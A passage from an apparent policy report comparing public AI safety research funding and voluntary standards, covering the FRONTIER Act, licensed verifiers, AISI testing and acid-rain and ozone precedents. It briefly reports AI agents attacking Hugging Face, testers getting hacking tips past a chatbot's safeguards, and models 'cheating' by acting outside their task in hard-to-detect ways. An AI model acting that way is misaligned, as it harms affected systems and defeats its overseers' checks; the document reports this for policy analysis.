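Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill focused on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a developer reaches the higher levels only if it passes both the revenue and the spending tests, so a laboratory that spent $15 billion on an advanced model and sold nothing would have only the lightest duties, even if it used the model heavily for its own research.

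The bill would also take some control over frameworks away from companies. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements. Companies would still choose their own risk thresholds, but a company would break the law if its framework left out a required subject.

#### Audits and licensed verifiers

The annual audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. The auditor would have access to the relevant staff, systems and records. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, with some redactions. By comparison, auditors under the White House Accord report to a committee of the company's board.

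A very large developer would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months. If it reported on 1 March that the developer's safeguards would not stop a determined user from getting help with a biological weapon, the developer and the government would receive the report at the same time. The developer would have until 15 March to explain its plan, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether the plan was good enough. By 31 March the developer would have to send the government its response, with the verifier's opinion, and publish a redacted version of the original report.

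The hardest part would be deciding what counts as adequate. Under the bill, mitigation is adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster could pass, because the expected loss is $50 billion. Most people would probably find a risk of that size alarming, and the victims might get few of the benefits. A verifier would also have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, which is also a problem for the economic models of safety spending.

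Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, calls the bill the most promising federal proposal so far. He likes that it licenses verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law, since good practice may change quickly. This approach depends on the verifiers being independent, but the developer would still choose and pay its own. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing their licence would have to be the main check on them.

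#### Emergency orders

The bill comes closest to the Seoul promise by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

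Such a power could stop a developer from releasing a model, which no audit can do. But it would apply only once the danger was present or impending, so it would be of little use against risks that build up over months without a clear warning.

The bill would also prevent the federal government from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way. The Institute for Law & AI had criticised the use of legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process. Under the bill, a company could ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order and challenge a final one in court. The bill could make it harder for an administration to use export restrictions, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when its real reason is an imminent catastrophe.

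### Federal preemption

The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers a narrower set of subjects but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of laws the provision targets.

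States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could choose to receive companies' reports and sue for the federal penalties. On most points the federal duties would be stronger than the state duties they replaced. For example, California gives a company 15 days to report most incidents, and the bill would give it three days.

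The danger would mainly come later. If a future administration appointed an Under Secretary who licensed weak verifiers, California could not respond with stricter audits of its own. Preemption would also apply to every AI developer, including those too small for the federal rules. If more efficient training methods let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the bill would impose no duties on the company and would bar states from imposing any on these subjects. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

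Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls the bill an improvement on the June draft but objects to its preemption of state laws and lack of a route for whistleblowers. Some conservatives also want states to keep their powers. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

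Earlier attempts to preempt state AI laws offered much less in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a later attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also failed. That December an executive order told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. If one of these efforts had fully succeeded, companies' voluntary frameworks might have outlasted the state laws based on them.

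### The rewrite after the elections

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

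The change to preemption would make the federal rules a minimum. Illinois, for example, could require audits twice a year, and developers would have to comply with both laws. States could keep testing stricter rules, but the bill would lose much of its appeal to companies that want a single set of national rules.

Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that legislators had not agreed on preemption or on which ideas should go into a final law. The bill expires when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted.

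### What the companies want

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. OpenAI, which was more wary of state rules, asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Companies would then have been able to meet a state legal requirement through a voluntary commitment that they could later withdraw from.

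OpenAI has since moved towards federal regulation. It called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, according to Reuters, and it supports compulsory outside audits. Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed to hire auditors under the Accord, so a law requiring audits would add little to their costs and would bind their rivals too. It could also protect them from a growing number of different state rules. Their support for audits is weak evidence that they would accept a law that let an official stop a product launch.

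### Three years without a federal law

The White House commitments of July 2023 were meant to last until regulations on substantially the same subjects came into force. Almost three and a half years later, Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, and for most of that time the commitments were the main national substitute for federal regulation.

The present White House also prefers to keep the rules voluntary. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies. Its June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Accord followed in September. In March, the administration had sent Congress a legislative framework covering subjects such as children's safety,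 electricity prices and intellectual property, according to the Associated Press. The White House is offering companies a voluntary text while resisting a binding one, which is roughly what the forestalling model would predict.

But the Accord doesn't seem to have ended interest in a law. Legislators have since circulated several bills, some with support from both parties, with proposals ranging from incident reporting to a "kill switch" for AI systems. A bill that Greg Casar introduced in the House five days before the Accord goes much further than any company standard. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. The elections came only five weeks after the Accord, so it is hard to tell whether the Accord would have reduced demand for a law in a quieter year.

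State laws may also prompt Congress to legislate, which the federal commitments did not do. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful about federal rules partly because states had been passing their own. IAPP's *A view from DC* said it was probably no coincidence that the House draft appeared soon after Illinois's legislature passed SB 315. If so, the framework moved from companies to states, whose laws then gave Congress a reason to act.

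### Other explanations for the new laws

Newsom and Hochul signed the first two state laws in 2025, so the AI incidents of 2026 cannot explain them. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315, and Obernolte and Trahan released their draft federal bill, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Advances in AI did affect the federal bill, though. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model moved Trahan to support it.

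Public opinion is another likely cause. Hendrix cites an Annenberg survey from early 2026 in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November exit poll in which AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters. Many of these voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about catastrophic risk, but the result gives legislators a reason to act on AI.

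These pressures better explain why legislators acted than what they wrote. The idea of a published document with capability thresholds and a procedure for updating it came largely from the companies and the researchers who worked with them, rather than from frightened voters. The FRONTIER Act even directs developers to incorporate widely accepted industry practices into their frameworks.

It is harder to show that legislators would have written something different without the Seoul commitments. SB 1047, introduced three months before the Seoul summit, already included a written safety plan and annual outside audits. The international pledge could not have influenced the bill, but company practice may have, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks by then.

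Outside audits, by contrast, were proposed as law first. Illinois's legislature and the House draft both proposed requiring them months before six companies accepted them in the Accord, so the Accord did not inspire those proposals. The companies may have expected audits to become compulsory and agreed to them either to prepare for the law or to make it seem less necessary.

The history of SB 53 is similarly ambiguous. Company frameworks may have helped California pass the law after SB 1047 failed, because they gave legislators a model that large developers had already accepted. They may also have made it easier to settle for a weaker law. Nobody can observe what California would have done without the frameworks.

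The 2023 commitments give mixed evidence on whether the practices companies followed most widely were the ones that became law. In Wang and colleagues' scoring, companies did best on marking AI-generated content, which California now requires of large providers. They did worst on protecting model weights, yet SB 53 requires developers to explain how they secure their weights. Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is not among the main duties in the state laws. Eight commitments are too few to settle much, but the comparison suggests that legislators also choose practices because companies have neglected them.

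## Whether publicly funded research prepares or postpones regulation

Company frameworks gave legislators an outline for a law, but the officials who enforce it also have to decide whether a particular model violates it. They need measurements to do this, and companies have little reason to develop measurements that officials could use against them. Publicly funded research can produce these measurements, but funding it can also give a government something to announce while it delays the law.

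### What a regulator needs

GCSE's *Science Forward* describes a structure common to many American environmental laws, in which scientists show that a substance endangers people and officials then enforce a research-based limit on exposure or concentration. An AI law of this kind would need a similar limit on what a model can do.

Suppose a law requires developers to restrict any model that can break into well-defended computer networks. Researchers build 100 practice networks and set the limit at 50 break-ins. A model gets into 30 of them with one attempt at each and 55 with ten, so the rules have to specify the number of attempts, as well as which tools the model may use and whether testers switch off its safeguards. If two laboratories follow the procedure and get very different scores, a developer will have a good case for challenging the restriction in court.

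Research can show that models scoring above 50 can usually get into a hospital's network, but politicians still have to decide how much of that risk the public should accept.

A regulator also has to know which requirements companies can meet. AISI's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, and the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Companies therefore could not currently obey a law requiring safeguards that nobody can get past. They might be able to meet a requirement that safeguards withstand a skilled team for 40 hours, and results like AISI's would help a regulator choose the number.

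A regulator also needs people who can run tests and defend the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that no federal institution has the technical depth and scale the Commerce Department needs for its AI work, and proposes a new government-funded laboratory. The original US AI Safety Institute started with very little. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a former member of its team recalls that it began with leftover money from the department's budget, and that Stanford University lent the speaker to the government free of charge. An institute with permanent staff could train people whom a later regulator might hire or borrow. Without them, the regulator would have to rely heavily on the companies' own testers in its first years.

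### From a finding to a rule

No frontier AI law yet seems to impose duties on a developer because of its model's score on a particular test. California's SB 53 covers developers based on their revenue and computing power, and lets them choose their own tests. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Tests of hacking ability have come closest to replacing it as a criterion.

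In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access. It published its findings six days later, which gave officials evidence that didn't come from the company selling the model.

The US institute next arranged regular testing. On 5 May it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). Trump's June executive order then set up a voluntary scheme for government review of models before release, with hacking ability, measured by classified tests, as the criterion.

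The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would make the review compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threats, and could take another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. The law would therefore protect people only if the government had enough trained testers.

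This bill came seven months after Mythos, which is quick, but it has not become law. It is hard to say how much public research contributed, since Anthropic's announcement would have alarmed officials even without government tests. The tests probably mattered more for how the scheme was designed, because a government that had never tested a model could hardly have planned a 30-day review.

### Legal powers for government institutes

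The most direct way to turn AISI into a regulator would be to give it legal powers to examine models and penalise companies that refuse. Members of the House of Lords have proposed steps towards this. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on statutory powers for AISI, citing recent events such as the Hugging Face attack. Lord Birt, supported by Lord Holmes, wants a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government has so far rejected.

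In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It wants a new regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, block a release and suspend a service. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee wants the regulator to be separate from AISI. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks were acceptable.

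A good argument for this separation is that companies have less reason to be open with someone who can fine them. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of attackers, says that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and report back. If AISI could fine them, their lawyers would probably insist on answering only the questions that the law required, and an engineer who might now mention a worrying result informally would keep quiet. Even a law that makes companies hand over their models can't easily compel this kind of help.

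Britain also has less bargaining power because most of the developers are American. The Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from examining some frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law could keep untested models off the British market, but it couldn't make the US government allow the tests.

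However, this episode also weakens the case for relying on goodwill, because AISI lost access even though it had no power to punish anyone. A legal right to test would at least give companies a commercial reason to lobby Washington on AISI's behalf, since they would need the test before they could sell in Britain.

Even with a separate regulator, companies would worry that AISI might pass on what it learned. INPO's reviewers faced the same difficulty because they occasionally shared their findings with the nuclear regulator. AISI could reduce this worry by publishing in advance which findings it would refer to the regulator, such as a serious flaw that a company had not fixed within 30 days.

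The UK government has not accepted the committee's plan. Narayan told Reuters in August that he would consider compulsory testing before release if it seemed likely to help, according to ITPro's *Reports*. A more radical bill from Labour MP Alex Sobel, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, would ban superintelligent AI, but it has no government backing.

In the United States, most proposals would make the government institute permanent without letting it give orders. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a bill that relies on voluntary standards, from Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn. The House Science Committee's text of H.R. 9363 (2026) allows but does not require the Commerce Secretary to study whether the institute needs more authority.

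Cantwell has since published principles for regulation by Congress that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Gottheimer and Lawler would have the NSA do the reviewing, and the FRONTIER Act would rely on a new Under Secretary and licensed verifiers. All three proposals could use research from CAISI, the US institute, without making it the enforcer.

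CAISSI would be an awkward choice of regulator. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. In 2025 the Department of Commerce also told CAISSI to help guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. If CAISSI argued against compulsory testing in the European Union, it would find it hard to impose the same tests in the United States.

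### Research as a reason to wait

Funding research is one of the easiest ways for a government to respond to public alarm. It costs little relative to national budgets, scientists welcome it, and no company has to change anything. Ministers can then answer demands for a law by saying that experts are still studying the problem. This is a form of forestalling in which the government, rather than an industry, reassures the public.

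Some of the UK government's conduct in 2026 fits this description. The AI bill that observers had expected since 2024 has not appeared, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Narayan promised in his October speech to "legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. Twelve days later the government announced the extra £120 million for AISI. AFP reported that the recent security incidents were putting pressure on governments to regulate.

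But the same events fit a government that is building expertise before it legislates. AISI's work has also made delay harder to defend. It has studied how models "cheat" by acting outside their task or against its rules, and found that more capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) lists this behaviour among the reasons for growing calls to slow AI development. A government that only wanted to buy time would be unwise to fund such findings and let the institute publish them.

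Waiting for research can also be the right decision. But suppose a rule would cost companies 10 a year and has a 50% chance of preventing harm worth 30 a year, and a year of research will show whether it works. Introducing the rule now has an expected benefit of 15 in the first year, at a cost of 10. If the government can repeal the rule when the results arrive, it should introduce it now and do the research at the same time.

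Suppose companies must also spend 20 on equipment that is worthless if the rule fails. Acting early then has an expected extra cost of 10, because the equipment is wasted half the time. This exceeds the net gain of 5, so waiting is better. If the possible harm is 60 a year instead of 30, the expected net gain in the first year rises to 20, and acting now is better. Research therefore justifies delay mainly when a rule is expensive to reverse and the danger is not growing quickly. A duty to report incidents costs little to reverse, so uncertainty about AI is a poor reason to postpone it.

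### Acid rain

The US National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) is the best-known case of research that critics accused of helping to delay regulation. Emissions from power stations were making rain more acidic and damaging lakes. President Carter called for ten years of research in 1979, and Congress set up the programme in 1980. Its annual budget grew from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987, according to the National Academies. *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border* (Schindler, 1992) puts the total cost at $570 million and the number of scientists at more than 3,000.

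One group within NAPAP was supposed to use the science to compare policy choices, with assessments due in 1985, 1987 and 1989. Pielke and Betsill (1997) report in *Policy for science for policy* that the programme moved towards natural science under a new director and disbanded the group. The first assessment came out two years late, and the next two never appeared. A final assessment came too late for the debate over the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments, which finally required power stations to cut their emissions. By NAPAP's own count, less than 10% of its money had gone to assessment.

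The 1987 assessment also shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of threshold. On the pH scale of acidity, a fall of one point means that water is ten times more acidic. The summary concluded that acid rain had damaged few American lakes, because few had a pH below 5. Earlier studies had found that damage began below 6. Schindler's team had deliberately lowered the pH of one Canadian lake from 6.5 to 5.05. Such a lake would lose about a third of its species from that change, yet by the summary's threshold it would have counted as undamaged. NAPAP later accepted 6 as the point where damage begins, and one of its representatives retracted the summary before Congress.

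Milton Russell, who chaired the board that reviewed NAPAP, considered it a long-term scientific success but judged its influence on the 1990 law "virtually nil", according to the abstract of his *NAPAP*. Pielke and Betsill call the influence indirect and unsystematic. Politicians were partly responsible for this limited influence. Russell says that some political forces wanted a law more than a full explanation of the issues, and a former senior official said that the Bush administration was in no hurry to publish a report that didn't support every part of its plan.

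NAPAP was more useful after the law had passed. Peterson and Shriner (2004), in *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface*, point out that its survey of lakes and streams in the 1980s gave later researchers a baseline for measuring whether the emission cuts worked. Both authors worked for the US Forest Service, which took part in the programme, but their point is sound. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* treats the 1990 amendments as NAPAP's legacy, which is harder to accept because the final assessment came too late and scientists had established the basic problem by the early 1970s.

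It is less certain whether the research delayed the law than whether it influenced it. In the abstract of *Science or politics NAPAP and Reagan*, the ecologist Orie Loucks charged that NAPAP's assessments were meant to support an earlier decision to postpone emission controls. Schindler similarly says that officials used the slogan "not enough is known" to justify both generous funding and the lack of controls. Both men had clashed with the programme. GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987), however, says the first assessment was late because managers underestimated the time and staff they needed to review it.

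The Reagan administration opposed acid rain controls and could have refused them without funding any research. The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) probably made the refusal easier to defend, but nobody has shown that a law would have passed much sooner without it.

### The ozone layer

Ozone research began with a similar scientific dispute but had a clearer link to law. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published evidence that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Congress held its first hearing on the issue that December. A federal task force formed in January 1975 and reported within about six months that there was cause for concern. It recommended that agencies start writing rules if the National Academy of Sciences agreed.

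The task force had also asked the Justice Department which agencies could regulate CFCs. The department found that under existing laws, agencies could regulate aerosols in pesticides, food, cosmetics and other consumer goods but not those in commercial, industrial and automotive use, so Congress knew which uses a new law had to cover.

The 1977 Clean Air Act Amendments required the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that, in his judgment, could reasonably be expected to harm the ozone layer and so endanger health or welfare. In 1978 the government used other laws to ban CFCs in most aerosols. In October 1980 the EPA acknowledged the danger from CFCs and proposed to freeze their production.

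Ronald Reagan won the presidency a month later, and his EPA did nothing further for several years. But it could not simply withdraw the finding, because a court could have reviewed the withdrawal and the agency would have needed scientific evidence that CFCs did not endanger people. Uncertainty had been the reason for doing nothing about acid rain, but under the 1977 law it left the duty to regulate CFCs in place.

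The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, sued the EPA in November 1984 for failing to act. In the settlement the agency agreed to more research and workshops, and to support the Vienna Convention, the international agreement that led to the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

Many accounts, including IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, give more credit to the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985. Pielke and Betsill reply that the EPA had agreed to negotiate with the campaigners before scientists published the discovery. They also note that the agency's proposed rule in December 1987 assumed that CFCs had not caused the hole. The lawsuit explains well why the United States returned to the talks, but the hole created public urgency that a legal settlement could not.

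Article 6 of the Protocol, quoted by NOAA, requires governments to reassess the controls at least every four years from 1990, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Governments have strengthened the Protocol several times without having to agree on a new treaty, starting with the 1990 decision to phase out CFCs.

### What separated the two cases

Ozone researchers had to answer a question that legislators had written into law, and the answer had consequences, whereas NAPAP's scientists were broadly instructed to study causes and effects and drifted towards questions that interested them. *Criteria for Successful Environmental Science Policies* similarly argues that research is most likely to help when it responds directly to what decision-makers need.

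Timing also mattered. The ozone task force reported while Congress was still writing its bills, whereas NAPAP's final assessment came too late for the law it was meant to inform. NAPAP had deadlines for its reports but missed them, and no campaign group sued to enforce them. The ozone law set no date for action on CFCs, and it took five years and a lawsuit to get from the EPA's finding to the settlement. A deadline seems to work only if someone outside the government can enforce it.

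The politics of the two problems also differed. A few large companies made CFCs, and effective substitutes became available. Acid rain came from power stations across the country, and controls were expensive. Even a better research programme might not have produced an acid-rain law under Reagan, so two cases can't show how much the design of the research mattered. Frontier AI resembles CFCs in having few producers, but there is no obvious substitute for a model that a developer has to withhold.

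A government could still easily copy the 1977 law. For example, an act funding AISI could require ministers to propose safeguards within 60 days, or publish evidence that the danger isn't real, if the institute finds a model that can break into well-defended networks without expert help. Campaigners could sue if ministers did neither. Legislators would need to set the threshold before the results came in, because officials who dislike the consequence might otherwise choose a convenient one, as critics suspected NAPAP of doing when it used a pH of 5.

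Such a clause would also give companies a reason to keep their models away from AISI, since AISI could not make a finding without a test. The act could address this by treating an untested frontier model as if it had crossed the threshold. Companies would then have more to gain from cooperating, even if AISI could not punish them.

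## Comparing the two measures by cost, timing and expected benefit

A government that wants to act on frontier AI before it has a law can fund safety research, ask companies to accept standards, or do both. The two measures differ in who pays for them, how soon they can start and why they might fail.

| | Public research funding | Voluntary standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, with some money from companies and charities | Companies and their customers; the government pays only for its negotiators |
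| Time to first effect | Days or weeks for tests by an existing institute; years for most grants | About three months from the White House Accord to its first deadlines |
| Who can block it | Legislators, ministers, and companies that refuse access to their models | Any company that refuses to sign |
| How easily someone can reverse it | At the next budget, or sooner if a minister orders it | At any time, by a company that withdraws or rewrites its policy |
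| How well outsiders can check its effect | They can see the spending and the papers, but can hardly measure the change in risk | They can see signatures and published policies, but little of what companies do |
| What it does for later law | Supplies tests and trained staff, but can be a reason to wait | Supplies wording and shows what companies can manage, but can reduce demand for a law |

Companies bear the cost of voluntary standards, so the standards look free to a government. A one-month delay to a product that earns $12 billion a year could cost its developer as much as $1 billion, which is more than UK AISI would spend in ten years at its regular budget. The $100 million a year that Jay Obernolte wants for the US institute would cost each American about 30 cents a year.

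Both measures are easy to undo, but research has more lasting results. The US institute survived the change of president in 2025, though the new administration shifted its focus to innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Other testers can keep using an institute's published methods, whatever happens to the institute. Legislators can also demand an explanation from a body whose budget they control. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports.

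Either measure takes much longer if it needs a new statute. The Future of AI Innovation Act would make the US institute permanent and support voluntary standards. A Senate committee approved a version in 2024, but MeriTalk reports that four senators had to introduce a new bill in February 2026.

### A formula for expected benefit

A rough estimate of what a measure achieves has to include its effect on the law as well as its direct effect:

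expected benefit = direct risk reduction + (change in the probability of law × risk reduction from law) + (probability of law × improvement in that law)

The numbers below are assumptions, chosen to show how the parts of the formula fit together. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, the same starting value as in Jones's model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* suggests that this is a reasonable value to try. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median answer was 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and 1% by 2030 if it progresses rapidly.

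Suppose also that a law would cut the risk by a fifth, or 0.2 percentage points, from 1% to 0.8%. Suppose voluntary standards would cut it by 3% if companies followed them fully, but companies follow only half of what they promise. The direct reduction from the standards is then 0.015 points. Half is close to the average score Wang and colleagues gave the White House signatories, although they scored public evidence rather than compliance itself.

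If the standards raise the chance of a law by 10 points, the benefit is

0.015 + (0.10 × 0.2) = 0.035 points.

If they lower it by 10 points, the benefit is

0.015 − (0.10 × 0.2) = −0.005 points,

so the standards do slightly more harm than good. They break even when they lower the chance of a law by 7.5 points, because 0.075 × 0.2 = 0.015.

A change of 7.5 points is small compared with the uncertainty about this effect. In the forestalling experiments, an industry-wide programme lowered officials' support for a law by more than that, although the experiments measured support on a 100-point scale rather than the chance that a law passes.

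The break-even point is low because the assumed law removes about 13 times as much risk as the standards. If the law removed only 5% of the risk, the standards could lower the law's chance of passing by 30 percentage points before they did net harm. If the standards removed 10% of the risk at half compliance and the law still removed 20%, the break-even point would be 50 percentage points. Much of the disagreement about voluntary standards may therefore come from different expectations about what a law would require.

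The formula slightly overstates the benefit of standards, because it counts their direct effect even if a law requires the same conduct. If the chance of a law is initially 40% and the standards add nothing once it passes, the break-even fall in that chance is about 5 points rather than 7.5.

Research works mainly through the last part of the formula. Suppose it raises the share of the risk that a law removes from 20% to 25%, an improvement of 0.05 points. With a 40% chance of a law, the benefit is

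0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 points.

This is more than the direct effect of the standards, but it is zero if no law ever passes. The two are equal if the chance of a law is 30%.

The 40% estimate is hard to assess. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The president's scepticism and the Senate's 60-vote threshold are reasons for a lower estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A government could restrict a single model without passing a law, so this forecast is only weak support for the 40% estimate.

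Research could also make a law less likely, as critics of the acid rain programme alleged. The formula above slightly understates this danger, since an improvement to a law is worth less when the law is less likely to pass. Without research, a 40% chance of a law that removes 0.2 points is worth 0.08 points on average, the same as a 32% chance of a better law that removes 0.25 points. So if funding research lowered the chance of a law by more than 8 percentage points, the better law would not make up for the loss.

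Cost makes little difference to these results. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans, the loss would be $340 trillion at $10 million a life, and lowering its probability by 0.02 percentage points would be worth $68 billion. Ten years of research at $100 million a year would cost $1 billion, and even improving the law from 20% to just 20.1% would be worth about $1.4 billion. Nobody could measure an improvement that small, so the calculation can't show that a particular programme is worth its cost. It does suggest that a government should worry less about the budget than about whether it has enough experts and political attention for both measures.

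### If the danger comes early

The estimates so far assume that everything is in place before the danger arrives. Suppose instead that standards work at once, a law takes two years to come into force, and research takes four years to improve it. If the 1% risk arrives evenly over a given period, the benefits in percentage points are:

| Period over which the risk arrives | Standards that raise the chance of law by 10 points | Standards that lower it by 10 points | Research |
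|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 4 years | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 years | 0.031 | −0.001 | 0.012 |
| 20 years | 0.033 | −0.003 | 0.016 |

If all of the danger comes within two years, research is useless and it doesn't matter whether standards forestall a law, because both the research and the law would arrive too late. If the danger is spread over ten or twenty years, the effect of standards on the chance of a law matters. Someone who thinks standards are as likely to raise that chance by 10 points as to lower it by the same amount would value them at 0.015 points in every row. On that view, research is the better choice if the risk is spread over more than 16 years.

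The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected most of the danger to come after 2030. The median expert estimated that if AI could match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the risk of catastrophe would be 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. This timing favours research and law, although research from 2026 may be of little use against the AI systems of 2050.

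The table also somewhat understates the benefit of research because it leaves out the direct effect of testing, which can produce findings within days. If government tests led developers to fix flaws that accounted for 1% of the risk, starting immediately, research would gain 0.01 points in every row.

A smaller disaster could change when a law passes. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to come by 2035. That implies about a 31% chance by 2035. After such an event, legislators would be in a hurry and would probably use whatever tests and draft rules already existed. If the event raised the chance of a law from 40% to 80%, research that had already improved the law would be worth 0.04 points instead of 0.02.

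### How research and standards depend on each other

A standard works only if somebody knows how to do what it requires and how to check that it was done. Companies promised in 2023 to protect their model weights, but a developer can't lock a model away while millions of people are using it. CSET says that even developing the option to protect some weights from state-backed thieves could take years. Until then, a standard would either require something impossible or allow protection that a foreign intelligence service could defeat. CSET suggests that American defence and intelligence research agencies fund work on secure ways to give users access to models, and that the results could become open protocols for any developer.

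Better tests from research could also lead companies to keep more of their promises, even without a law, because outsiders could show when they had broken them. In the worked example, raising compliance from half to three-quarters would increase the direct effect of standards from 0.015 to 0.0225 points.

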